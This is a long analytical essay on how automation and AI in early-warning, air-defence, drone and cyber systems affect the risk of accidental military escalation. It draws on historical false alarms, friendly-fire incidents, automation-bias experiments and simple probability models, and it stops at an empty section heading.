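A faulty 46-cent chip had caused all of this. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to check that the lines worked. The message had the same format as a real attack report, with zeros for the numbers of missiles, and the chip was randomly changing some of them to twos.

The duty officers suspected an error from the start. The satellites and radars showed no launches, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and screens at different command posts showed different attacks. SAC and the Pentagon had two alarms between them, but both had come through the same NORAD circuit, so the second added no evidence of an attack. The lack of detections by the sensors, some of which fed the command posts directly, was strong evidence against one. In the worked example, if one system gives an alarm and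 an independent one does not, the chance of an attack drops from 1% to about 1 in 10,000.

The military response kept growing after people had stopped believing the alert. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference partly to end the incident by making sure everyone knew there was no attack. But under Pacific Command's procedures, such a conference was a reason to ready its airborne command post, and that aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display. Three days later the fault came back, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

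A well-known story about Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, probably belongs to the same night. Brzezinski was woken by a call reporting 250 Soviet missiles, then by another reporting 2,200. He was a minute from ringing the president, who would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation, when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dated this to 9 November 1979, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, puts it at 3 a.m. on 3 June 1980. June fits better, because the November alarm came at breakfast time in Washington and a chip inserting twos would produce a number like 2,200.

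Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June incidents had brought the United States nowhere near nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly at each step. But Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose work the National Security Archive summarises, worried that officers might have been more nervous and launched the bombers, or done something worse, if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time or there had been a serious political crisis. The base-rate calculation supports Sagan's worry. The June incidents did not escalate because there was no second, independent alarm, and a Soviet test launch could have supplied one.

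Reporters at the time also asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet duty officers might detect the American alert and raise their own. An official could not promise that this would never happen and said he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as America's. In such a case the Soviet sensors would have been working properly, because the bombers were preparing to take off.

### Petrov and the five missiles

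The best-known Soviet false alarm came shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. A satellite in the Oko early-warning system reported an American missile launch, then four more. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in the bunker outside Moscow that monitored the system, with orders to pass warnings up the chain of command. Tension was high because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people.

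Petrov decided in less than five minutes that the warning was false. In an interview quoted in Daily Kos' *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago* (2013), he called the decision partly a guess. His superiors had often told him that an American attack would be massive, and he could not see why anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles. Physics Today's *nuclear false alarm* adds that he distrusted the new satellites and that ground radars showed nothing unusual. The radars may have reassured him more than they informed his decision, since they would have picked up real missiles only some minutes later. The satellite had registered sunlight reflected from cloud tops as a launch.

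All five warnings came from the satellite system, so they were closer to one piece of evidence than to five. Petrov also used knowledge the system lacked, about what an enemy would want to achieve. Software trained to recognise launches would not account for that unless its designers had thought to include it. His reasoning could have been wrong, because an enemy might use a handful of missiles to destroy the Soviet leadership before the main attack. The story also rests heavily on his own recollections, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack. Several governments have since pledged to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, but that arrangement already existed that night, and the person in control had a few minutes and one source of data.

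### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Gulf when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed an aircraft flying slowly and climbing. But the crew concluded that it was descending towards them at fighter speed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. Captain Will Rogers ordered two missiles launched when the airliner was nine miles away. It had been in the air for about seven minutes, and Rogers had known of it as a possible threat for less than four. All 290 people on board died, and the Security Council took up the case that month.

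Part of the confusion may have come from a change in track numbers. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, Rogers asked about the approaching aircraft by its track number, 4474, and was told that 4474 was descending at 450 knots. But the computer had meanwhile switched the airliner to 4131, the number another ship was using for it, and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet elsewhere over the Gulf, so the answer correctly described the jet. A Naval Postgraduate School study, *The Vicennes incident*, treats the switch as one possible explanation of why the crew thought the airliner was descending.

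The captain of a second American ship, the Sides, correctly judged that the aircraft was an airliner. His radar showed it climbing steadily, and he detected no emissions typical of a fighter. But he assumed the Vincennes had better information because of its Aegis radar, so he did not pass on his assessment.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the incident as a case of "algorithm aversion", rejecting a machine's advice when it would have been better to follow it. In its account, Aegis identified the aircraft correctly and the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own judgment. The term fits the result better than the process, because the crew misread the display rather than deciding to distrust it. Telling them to trust the machine more would not have helped. The other captain's silence is closer to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's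 output without enough checking, although he was deferring to a radar picture he had not seen.

### Patriot and allied aircraft in 2003

On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq and killed both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the jet's identification equipment did not answer the battery's signal. The American crew had about a minute to decide. British investigators believed that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the jet changed course. They also found that the battery was operating alone, without wider information that might have shown the crew a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. Ten days later another battery, misled by the false missile track described earlier, killed the pilot of a US Navy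 F-18.

According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during the 30 days of major combat, while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The units fired at two allied flights, or only about one in 20,000, but because there were so few real targets, nearly one in five of their engagements was against an ally. The board found that Patriot's operating rules were largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software.

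The Army had known about the identification problem beforehand. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) describes an Army briefing that found too few positive identifications of aircraft in earlier exercises and tests, and recommended running the batteries manually. The Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had been determined enough to fix a fault seen in so many exercises.

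Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, told the Los Angeles Times (*Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*) that there was never a reason to fire at an airplane, because Iraq's air force was grounded. That rule is sensible, but it would probably not have saved either jet, because in both cases the computer had identified the jet to the crew as a missile.

### Experiments on automation bias

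Individual incidents don't show how often people defer to machines in general. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants practised identifying aircraft in five images with no time limit. They then judged ten more as friendly or hostile, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. After most answers, a supposed team member gave them advice that was right or wrong at random, and they could then change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

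Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. Those with a moderate background in AI (knowledge of it, familiarity with it and experience using it) deferred to it most, switching after 25% of its suggestions, compared with 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. The paper suggests that a little knowledge gives people confidence in AI before they have learned its limits. People who had done well during practice were also less likely to switch. Participants followed the well-tested human adviser most often, so they did not simply prefer machines.

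These figures measure willingness to defer rather than bias, because switching was often correct. The participants were also poor at the task, getting an average of 2.65 of the five practice images right, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, but a trained radar operator has more reason to stick with their own judgment.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, who are closer to that position. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of the easier trials, against 9.0% for the public. Looking only at trials where the AI was wrong, and adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores, they estimated the rates at about 8% and 18%.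 The cadets also followed a well-tested adviser nearly twice as often as one still in testing.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and concludes that aversion is much more common than bias. The 45% figure may be too high. Five easy rounds for each of 236 cadets, with AI advice in 44% of them, makes about 519 trials. The paper's total is 516, so it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who was right and kept the same answer after the AI agreed would count as having rejected good advice.

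The lower rate of bias among cadets is encouraging, but it does not prove that their training caused it. The cadets had volunteered, were much better at the practice task, and took the survey three years after the public did. The study did not test them in combat, and it could not detect errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine has raised no alarm.

Both experiments let people form their own opinion before they saw the machine's output. The Patriot crews in 2003 could not do this, because the first thing they saw was a track that the computer had already labelled. Missile-warning officers are in much the same position unless they have a separate source of data.

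### Whether better AI would help

The case for AI in warning systems is that it could make fewer mistakes than older software or tired people, and analyze data faster, leaving more of the available time for judgment. Earlier technology also gave people more time. The National Security Archive notes that the radars of the early 1960s gave about 15 minutes' warning of a Soviet missile attack, and that satellites later raised this to between 25 and 30. On the Vincennes, the crew misread the data they had, and software that clearly displayed "climbing, in a civilian corridor" might have saved 290 lives.

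PBS also credits warning systems with reassuring American and Russian leaders for decades that no attack was under way. In the worked example, where the system detects 99% of attacks, a day without an alarm lowers the chance of an attack from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 10 million. Better detection would make the absence of an alarm more reassuring, because a system that detected 99.9% of attacks would lower the chance to about 1 in 100 million.

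It does almost nothing to make the alarms more believable. For that, AI would have to greatly reduce the number of false ones. With a tenth as many, an alarm would be right about 9% of the time, and with a hundredth as many, about half the time. At the lower rate, the system would give one false alarm in 100,000 days, or 274 years. Nobody could confirm that rate by watching the system run, so its owners would have to rely on simulated attacks designed by people who have never seen a real one.

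A new AI system's errors would also have to be independent of the existing sensors' errors. American missile warning relies on two kinds of evidence, the heat of a rocket motor and the missile's radar echo, because sunlight on clouds can cause a false heat reading but not a false radar echo. A single AI model that combined the two might use the data more efficiently, but a fault in the model would then affect both. AI would be safer as an additional check, with the separate sensor displays left in place. Some of the most useful repairs after June 1980 required no AI. NORAD installed a screen showing what it was sending to the other command posts and stopped using the attack format for line checks. SAC told its duty officer that, under most conditions, NORAD's data should be compared with the direct sensor feeds before the bombers were alerted.

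Commanders decide whether people get the time that AI saves. Before 2026, according to Kahn and colleagues, an American corps using the Maven targeting system needed only 20 people to match the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. During the war with Iran, Maven reportedly brought commanders in minutes information that used to take hours or days. The US military chose to use this speed to hit thousands of targets in a short period, but a commander worried about escalation could choose differently. A destroyer captain facing a sea-skimming missile has much less freedom, because the ship must respond before the missile arrives.

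The people in charge would still need to be able to disagree with a machine that is nearly always right. A research review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose an aid is wrong in 10% of cases and its operators catch nine out of ten of its mistakes, so that 1% of decisions go wrong. If a better aid is wrong in only 1% of cases but its operators have stopped checking, 1% of decisions still go wrong. The operators have also lost the habit of doubt, which they would need if an opponent deceived the sensors. Commanders can maintain that habit by including unannounced false alarms in exercises. They must run these on separate equipment to avoid repeating the incident of November 1979, when simulated missiles appeared on live screens.

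## How speed changes the incentive to strike first, delegate or hold back

Petrov's alarm showed five missiles, and the Soviet Union would still have had thousands of warheads after they landed, so waiting was fairly safe. Waiting is riskier for a government that expects the first strike to decide the war, and such a government may act on an alarm it only half believes.

Thomas Schelling, an American economist and nuclear strategist, described a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational players who understood this predicament could still end up attacking each other.

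### The first-strike threshold

Suppose a state would lose 100 if it were struck first, 60 if it struck first, and nothing if peace held. If its leaders put the chance of an attack at p, they would lose 100p on average by waiting and 60 by striking, whatever the rival had planned. They do better by striking when p is above 60%. In general, the threshold is the loss from striking first divided by the loss from being struck first.

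Suppose fast weapons can destroy much of the rival's force before it responds, so that a government loses only 30 by starting the war and its threshold falls to 30%. In the earlier example of false alarms, a single alarm during a crisis made an attack about 50% likely. A government with a 60% threshold would wait after that alarm, but one with a 30% threshold would strike, and about half the time it would hit a state that had not planned an attack.

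| Situation | Cost of striking first | Cost of being struck | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| Speed makes striking first cheaper | 30 | 100 | 30% |
| Speed makes a surprise attack more damaging | 60 | 200 | 30% |
| Striking first is cheap, but forces are hard to destroy | 30 | 50 | 60% |
| Retaliation is equally bad whoever starts | 100 | 100 | never strikes |

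The last two rows describe the classic remedy. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling wanted forces that would not have to "go off like a match in a fireworks factory" when the warning lights flashed. Submarines and dispersed missiles meet this need because they can survive an attack and then retaliate, an ability strategists call second-strike capability.

So far p has been fixed, but the rival's leaders are making the same calculation. Suppose each side has a 10% chance of attacking for reasons of its own, and becomes 0.7 percentage points more likely to strike for each point of probability it assigns to an attack by the other. A's leaders start by putting the chance of an attack by B at 10%. They add 7 points because B also fears an attack by A, then 4.9 points because B expects A to be afraid too, and so on. The total is 10/(1 − 0.7), or about 33%, which is enough to cross the lower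 threshold even though neither side wanted a war. If each point of fear added only 0.5 points, the total would be 20%, and both sides would hold back.

This gradual build-up occurs only if chance plays a part in each side's behaviour, because a government with a known threshold either strikes or doesn't. Unreliable warning systems introduce that chance. A lower threshold probably also makes the build-up steeper, since less fear is then enough to make a government strike.

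This calculation leaves out most of what governments do in a crisis. They can disperse their forces, call the other side or wait another hour, and they know that a war they start may go worse than their planners promise. History also suggests that leaders rarely act on this kind of fear. In 1995 the political scientist Dan Reiter found that only three wars between states since 1816 were pre-emptive, meaning that a state started them because it believed an attack on it was imminent.

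### Whether speed really favours the attacker

According to Grauer's *Article Review 137* (2020), Michael Horowitz argued in *When Speed Kills* (2019) that the speed of autonomous weapons could give states a reason to strike first, but that fear about the weapons' reliability could hold them back. An attacker does not know how well its own weapons will work or how the defender's machines will respond. If a first strike has an even chance of working as hoped, with a loss of 30, and an even chance of failing, with a loss of 90, the average loss is 60 and the threshold returns to 60%.

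Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, is more worried. He argues that AI could aggravate three causes of inadvertent escalation that the political scientist Barry Posen identified during the Cold War. The first is the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures look threatening to another. The second is the fog of war, in which leaders misread events because information is poor or overwhelming. The third is offensive military doctrine, which encourages commanders to attack the enemy's radars and command posts early, even though the enemy may need them to control its nuclear weapons.

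China is Johnson's main example. Its nuclear and conventional missile forces are intermingled, and American doctrine favours early strikes on command systems. Chinese leaders could therefore mistake a US attack meant to win a conventional battle for the start of an attempt to disarm China, and might then feel they had to use their nuclear weapons or lose them. Johnson adds that Chinese analysts tend to overestimate American military AI, often relying on outdated or inaccurate projections. The threshold for nuclear use depends on whether a state believes a disarming strike against it might work, regardless of whether it would.

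Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, doubts that AI will make nuclear forces much easier to destroy. To disarm a country with mobile missiles, an attacker would have to track all the launchers at once, pass their positions to its own weapons, and hit them before they moved. Submarines are even harder to target, because small underwater drones have limited power and radio works badly under water. These difficulties give an attacker good reason to hesitate, but they may not reassure a defender who fears a disarming strike.

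Two other articles in the collection that Grauer reviewed help narrow the disagreement. Jacquelyn Schneider argued that the danger comes more from new weak points than from new weapons. If a force relies on one central information network, its enemy has a reason to attack that network early, and the force has a reason to strike before losing it. A more dispersed network gives both sides less reason to strike early. Caitlin Talmadge studied the Cold War and concluded that new technology by itself rarely created a motive to escalate. More often, it accelerated pressures that came from political and military choices.

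Nobody has observed a state striking first because of AI. Horowitz thinks the evidence is too thin for even a weak empirical claim about AI's effect on nuclear stability. Johnson's case also rests mainly on theory and on the writings of Chinese, Russian and American strategists. At most, the argument suggests that speed makes states more willing to strike first if they already think their forces are vulnerable.

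### How fear of a faster rival removes human checks

A state that would never strike first may still decide that responding slowly is too dangerous. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, a 2018 article in an American military journal, describes how people in and on the loop could become liabilities as reaction times shrink. Johnson (2022), in *Delegating strategic decision-making to machines*, calls pre-delegating the use of force to machines "automating escalation".

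Suppose a human check takes 20 seconds and prevents accidents that would do each side an average of 10 units of damage. If a fight breaks out with a rival that has already dropped its check, the slower side suffers an extra 40 units. A side is therefore better off dropping its check when the chance of such a fight is above 25%, because a quarter of 40 is 10. Neither side can inspect the other's software, so each has to estimate that chance from speeches, budgets and exercises. If side A puts it at 30% and drops its check, side B has good reason to raise its own estimate and do the same. The two sides are then equally fast again, but without the checks they are exposed to more accidents.

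In this version, both sides would keep their checks if each were confident that the other was keeping its own. The problem is harder if being faster also brings a gain of more than 10, for instance because the faster side usually wins. Each side is then better off without its check whatever the other does, so reassurance alone will not persuade them to keep their checks.

Nuclear history offers a partial precedent for delegation. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) notes that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave military commanders authority to launch nuclear weapons in various circumstances. The Soviet Perimeter system went further. Once someone switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them and had also lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority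 to an officer in a protected bunker.

Perimeter may have made it easier for Soviet leaders to wait, because if they trusted it to retaliate after their deaths, they had less reason to launch on an unconfirmed warning. What a state delegates therefore matters as much as whether it delegates. Delegating retaliation after a confirmed attack can make a first strike less likely, whereas delegating the response to a suspected attack makes false alarms more dangerous. The weapons in the strait are authorized to respond to suspected attacks, because a close-range gun would be useless if it had to wait for confirmation.

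Horowitz gives reasons to expect restraint. Armed forces want weapons that work, leaders dislike having their options limited, and both want firm control over anything capable of mass destruction. The US Air Force, for example, chose not to pursue an uncrewed nuclear role for its new B-21 bomber. He expects states confident of their ability to retaliate to take fewer risks with AI, and thinks vulnerable nuclear powers such as North Korea or Pakistan might be tempted to take more. Autocratic governments may have another reason to take such risks, because they often distrust their own officers. He also accepts that fear of a fast conventional defeat could push states towards pre-delegation or launch on warning (firing before the enemy's missiles have landed). According to NTI's *Risky Business*, a summary of an earlier seminar, he pointed out that fighting at machine speed can make a country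 lose sooner as well as win sooner.

His argument about control is most convincing for nuclear weapons. It is weaker for a ship's gun or a drone interceptor, where commanders already accept automatic modes because they would otherwise be hit.

Official statements follow the same division. China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States have said they will keep AI out of key decisions about nuclear weapons, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control them. Outside the nuclear field, recent American statements stress speed, as General Gainey did in a 2025 speech on drone defences. In a January 2026 AI strategy, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told the department to accept that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not quite do what its makers intend. He was referring to how quickly the military adopts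 AI, not how quickly weapons fire.

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command would not by itself authorise any machine to shoot either. But rivals have to guess how far the United States will go, and they will probably treat a four-star command as evidence. Their guess matters because in the calculation above, B drops its check based on what it believes about A.

### Signals that a machine may miss

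Rivals in a crisis often communicate by what they do. A captain who fires across another ship's bow is threatening to do worse, and one who turns away is offering to stop. These signals work only if the other side recognises them.

If the destroyer's captain in the strait stopped firing as a gesture of restraint, the uncrewed boat's software, which has no category for such gestures, might classify the lull as reloading or as a good moment to attack. It could also misread a warning shot, since on radar a shell that lands 200 metres ahead looks much like a near miss. A ship that turns away may seem to be moving into a better firing position. Engineers could teach the software to recognise some of these signals, but only if they knew in advance what the rival's signals look like. An enemy who learned which manoeuvre made the boat stop shooting could also use it as a trick.

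People watching from headquarters cannot tell a machine's act from a leader's decision. Suppose B's government thinks there is a 10% chance that A is hostile and planning an attack. If officers decide when to fire, a hostile A would shoot down a stray drone in 80% of encounters and a peaceful A in 10%. When A shoots down the drone, the chance that it is hostile rises to 47%. But if a peaceful A has left its guns in automatic mode and they would shoot in 40% of encounters, the chance rises to only 18%, because the shot is much weaker evidence of A's intentions.

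Automation can therefore have a calming effect, as long as the other side knows about it. If B doesn't know that A's guns are automatic, it will wrongly put the chance at 47%, which is above the lower of the two thresholds for striking first. A government that wants to avoid a war can also accept the excuse that a machine caused an attack, but a state that attacked on purpose could blame its software.

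Conciliatory signals become less informative in the same way. Suppose B now thinks A is equally likely to be hostile or peaceful, and A stops firing. If a peaceful A would pause 60% of the time and a hostile one 10%, the pause lowers B's estimate of the chance that A is hostile from 50% to 14%. If a hostile A's automatic weapons would pause 40% of the time anyway, perhaps to reload or because they had lost their target, the estimate falls only to 40%.

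A state might also automate to make a threat more believable. Schelling compared nuclear crises to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other has to. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether an automated nuclear threat has this effect. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. Participants first read a vague version of the warning, then an explicit nuclear threat in which either Putin kept the decision to launch or an AI system would launch automatically.

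In a survey of 800 British citizens, the automated threat raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by about 12 percentage points compared with the threat that Putin controlled. It also raised the share strongly opposed to defying him from 10.9% to 20%. But it increased the perceived risk of an accidental launch by more than 13 points. In a second survey, of about 1,060 people, the wording no longer stressed that a computer would have the final say. People still found the automated threat more believable than the one Putin controlled, but its effect on willingness to defy him was no longer statistically significant.

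The researchers then tested the softer wording on 117 members of the British parliament. The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% whether or not the threat was automated, but they were about 9 points less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates about the automated threat, or may have thought it easier to justify backing down from a machine.

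These results show some temptation to automate, though less among people with political power. The experiment told participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order and, in the automated version, that the system was on. In a real crisis, a state would find it hard to prove what its software would do, or that nobody could switch it off. If its adversary didn't know or believe this, the state would gain nothing from automating and would still be unable to back down.

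### Whether losing a drone calms a crisis

Uncrewed weapons may also give leaders more room to hold back. When an enemy destroys a drone, nobody dies, no family appears on television and no pilot needs rescuing, so the government can treat the loss as damage to property. It can also keep people out of danger by sending a drone where it would otherwise have sent a crew.

Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested this idea with wargames and published the results in 2022. He gave separate groups of national security professionals the same crisis, except that some learned the enemy had shot down an aircraft with a crew and others that it had shot down a drone. The groups that lost a drone retaliated with more restraint, a difference he could attribute to the type of aircraft because the rest of the scenario was the same. Wargames involve few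 players and no real deaths, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but they allow a closer comparison than historical cases usually do.

On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. The United States said the drone had been over international waters, and Iran said it had been in Iranian airspace. President Donald Trump approved strikes on Iranian radars and missile batteries, then called them off. He said that the strikes might have killed about 150 people, which he considered disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft, and that a crew on board would have made "a big, big difference". An Iranian commander claimed that an American patrol plane with more than 30 people aboard had been flying nearby and that Iran had chosen not to fire at it. If so, whether an aircraft carried a crew mattered to both governments.

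Events six months later support the same conclusion. In December 2019 a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor, and the United States blamed a militia backed by Iran. The United States bombed the militia two days later, and after protesters attacked its embassy in Baghdad it killed Qassem Soleimani, one of Iran's most powerful generals. Much else had changed by then, so the comparison is only suggestive. The decision in the drone case was also close. Trump had already approved the strikes, and he had hours to change his mind.

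The opposing argument is that cheap, crewless probes make incidents more frequent. A government that would hesitate to send a pilot over a rival's coast may send a drone every week, and the rival may shoot down drones more readily than crewed aircraft. In September 2025 about 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace in one night, and NATO aircraft shot some of them down. Poland requested formal consultations with its allies, but NATO did not strike back. Twenty crewed Russian aircraft would have caused a much graver crisis, but Russia would have been far less likely to send them.

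The two effects can offset each other. Suppose one incident a year involves a crewed aircraft, with a 10% chance of leading to military strikes. If each drone incident has a 2% chance, drones make strikes less likely overall as long as they cause fewer than five incidents a year. With ten drone incidents a year, the chance of at least one round of strikes is about 18%. No one has good figures for how often incidents occur or how likely they are to lead to strikes, partly because governments often don't disclose the drones they lose.

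A drone can also start a crisis that soon involves people. On 10 February 2018 an Israeli helicopter shot down an Iranian drone that had entered Israel from Syria. Israel then bombed the base in Syria that had controlled the drone, Syrian air defences brought down an Israeli F-16, and Israel attacked a dozen more targets. All this happened in one morning, with people making the decisions. The fighting was heaviest after Israel lost a crewed aircraft, although both airmen survived.

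The calming effect depends on a person noticing that nobody has died. Trump could weigh the loss of a drone against 150 lives, but a boat programmed to respond to gunfire will react the same way whether the destroyer has hit a drone or a crewed helicopter, unless its designers have made it distinguish between them. The boat's missile would also be heading for a ship with about 300 people on board.

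## Automated cyber operations and blaming the wrong party

In the strait, both navies at least knew whose ships were nearby. A fight between computer networks can be much faster, and the two sides may not know whom they are fighting. A message can go halfway round the world and back in about a third of a second, so if the software on both sides replied immediately, they would exchange about 200 rounds a minute. With a multiplier of 1.02, the exchange would become about 52 times as intense in that minute, whereas at the two ships' 30 rounds a minute it would not double.

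Only prepared cyber responses can happen at machine speed. Software can block an address or flood a machine with traffic almost immediately, but breaking into an unfamiliar network usually takes hours or longer. Attackers can also run out of flaws to exploit, because victims repair the ones they discover.

Spying and preparing an attack begin in the same way. An intruder who can read a power company's files can often delete them too, and the victim may detect the intrusion without knowing its purpose. In February 2024, American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had broken into US energy, water and transport networks to be able to disrupt them in a crisis. The agencies inferred this purpose partly from the choice of targets, which offered little worth spying on. China denied the accusation.

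### A counterattack on the wrong country

In a hypothetical case, unknown intruders take over a computer at a shipping company in neutral country C and use it to enter country A's naval supply network. A's software detects the intrusion, traces it one step back to the shipping company and disables the computer, as its rules allow. That computer also schedules the cranes at C's main port, so the port stops working. C's investigators trace the damage to A's navy.

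C correctly identifies A as its attacker but doesn't know about the first intrusion, because the evidence is on A's secret network. To C, a foreign navy has shut down its port for no reason. If C also has software that retaliates, A and C could end up fighting each other even though neither carried out the first intrusion. This is inadvertent escalation, because A meant to disable the machine but did not expect a neutral country to see this as an attack on itself.

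Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack and on whose behalf. Security Council Report points out that a link to a particular device may not reveal who ordered or supported the operation. To hold a state responsible, investigators have to show a clear connection to the operation, such as control, funding or at least knowing tolerance. Attackers can also plant false evidence. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained code that pointed to North Korea, but American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers.

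The United States has at least considered automatic counterattacks. In 2014 Edward Snowden, a former contractor who had leaked National Security Agency (NSA) documents, told Wired magazine about a programme named MonsterMind. It would detect traffic patterns typical of foreign cyberattacks, block the attacks and then counterattack without human involvement, according to a passage quoted in Reason's *New Snowden Profile in Wired Reveals New NSA Secrets Like 'MonsterMind'*. Snowden objected that attackers often route their traffic through innocent countries. SecurityWeek reports his example of someone in China making an attack look Russian, so that the United States retaliates against Russia.

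Accounts differ on how far the programme got. SecurityWeek wrote that the NSA was developing it, while The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program* reported that the agency had planned it. No public evidence shows that the NSA ever switched it on. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons would not have covered the programme because it exempts cyberspace.

The case for automatic counterattack is weaker on computer networks than at sea. A ship has to destroy an incoming missile, but a network's owner can often block an intruder or disconnect a machine without touching anyone else's property. Blocking can fail against an attacker who keeps switching to new addresses, and disabling the computer that directs the attack may then be the only quick way to stop it. Even so, a government could let software defend the government's own network at machine speed and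 require a person to approve any operation on computers in another country.

### Solar Sunrise

In February 1998 the United States was sending about 2,000 marines and a third aircraft carrier to the Gulf because Iraq had barred UN weapons inspectors from several sites. In the same weeks, intruders got into at least 11 American military computer systems, according to the National Security Archive (2023). The systems were unclassified, but the military needed systems like these for logistics, administration and accounts when it deployed forces. Investigators named the intrusions Solar Sunrise, and Deputy Defence Secretary John Hamre called them the most organised and systematic the Pentagon had seen.

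Investigators traced the intrusions through Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the few gateways into Iraq. Officials wondered whether Iraq was attacking. After three weeks, investigators found two teenagers in Cloverdale, California, guided by an older teenager in Israel.

Suspecting Iraq was reasonable. If investigators had first put the chance of Iraqi involvement at 10%, and expected a trail through Emirnet in 60% of Iraqi attacks but only 5% of others, finding that trail would have raised the chance to about 57%. A government that retaliated against Iraq on this evidence would have about a 43% chance of hitting the wrong country. If someone might be trying to frame Iraq, the trail is even weaker evidence, because that person would route the attack through Emirnet on purpose.

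The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security* reported that the intrusions also passed through sites in Germany, France, Israel and Taiwan. An automatic counterattack on the last machine in the chain could have hit any of these places. If it had disabled Emirnet, it might also have cut one of Iraq's few outside links in the month when UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan negotiated the inspectors' access in Baghdad. Investigators instead steered the intruders towards systems that were already compromised, fed them worthless files, and sought nine court orders to trace them.

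### Networks that carry nuclear orders

Some military systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces, an overlap that strategists call entanglement. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, analysed the danger in a 2018 article. American early-warning satellites detect both conventional and nuclear missiles, and some communications satellites carry orders to both kinds of force. If a rival broke into one of these systems to read messages or gain an advantage in a conventional war, Washington might think the rival was trying to disable its nuclear forces. China could misread an American intrusion in the same way, because its conventional and nuclear missile forces are intermingled, which worries Johnson.

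A cyber intrusion can be harder to interpret than a bomb, because the victim may not know how far the intruder got or whether the system will still work when needed. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States left open a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on its nuclear command and warning systems, and Russia's 2020 nuclear doctrine contains a similar provision.

The more often states probe such networks merely to spy, the less alarming a probe should be. Suppose a rival planning to disable the victim's nuclear forces would certainly probe the network first, and a rival with no such plan would do so 40% of the time. If the victim put the chance of such a plan at 2% in peacetime, discovering a probe would raise that estimate to about 5%. If the estimate started at 20% in a crisis, the probe would raise it to about 38%, which is above the 30% threshold for striking first in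 the earlier example but below the 60% one.

If an informal taboo on this kind of spying led peaceful rivals to probe only 5% of the time, discoveries would be rarer, but each one in the crisis would raise the estimate to about 83%. States would therefore gain most from a taboo they could trust each other to keep completely.

No government is publicly known to have readied nuclear weapons because of a cyber intrusion. The closest cases suggest that governments respond calmly. In December 2020 the US Department of Energy found malware from a Russian espionage campaign on its business networks, including those of the agency that maintains American nuclear warheads. The department said the malware had not reached essential security functions, and the United States responded months later with sanctions and expulsions. But the discovery came in peacetime, and the spies had not got into the systems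 that transmit launch orders.

### How much of an operation AI agents carry out

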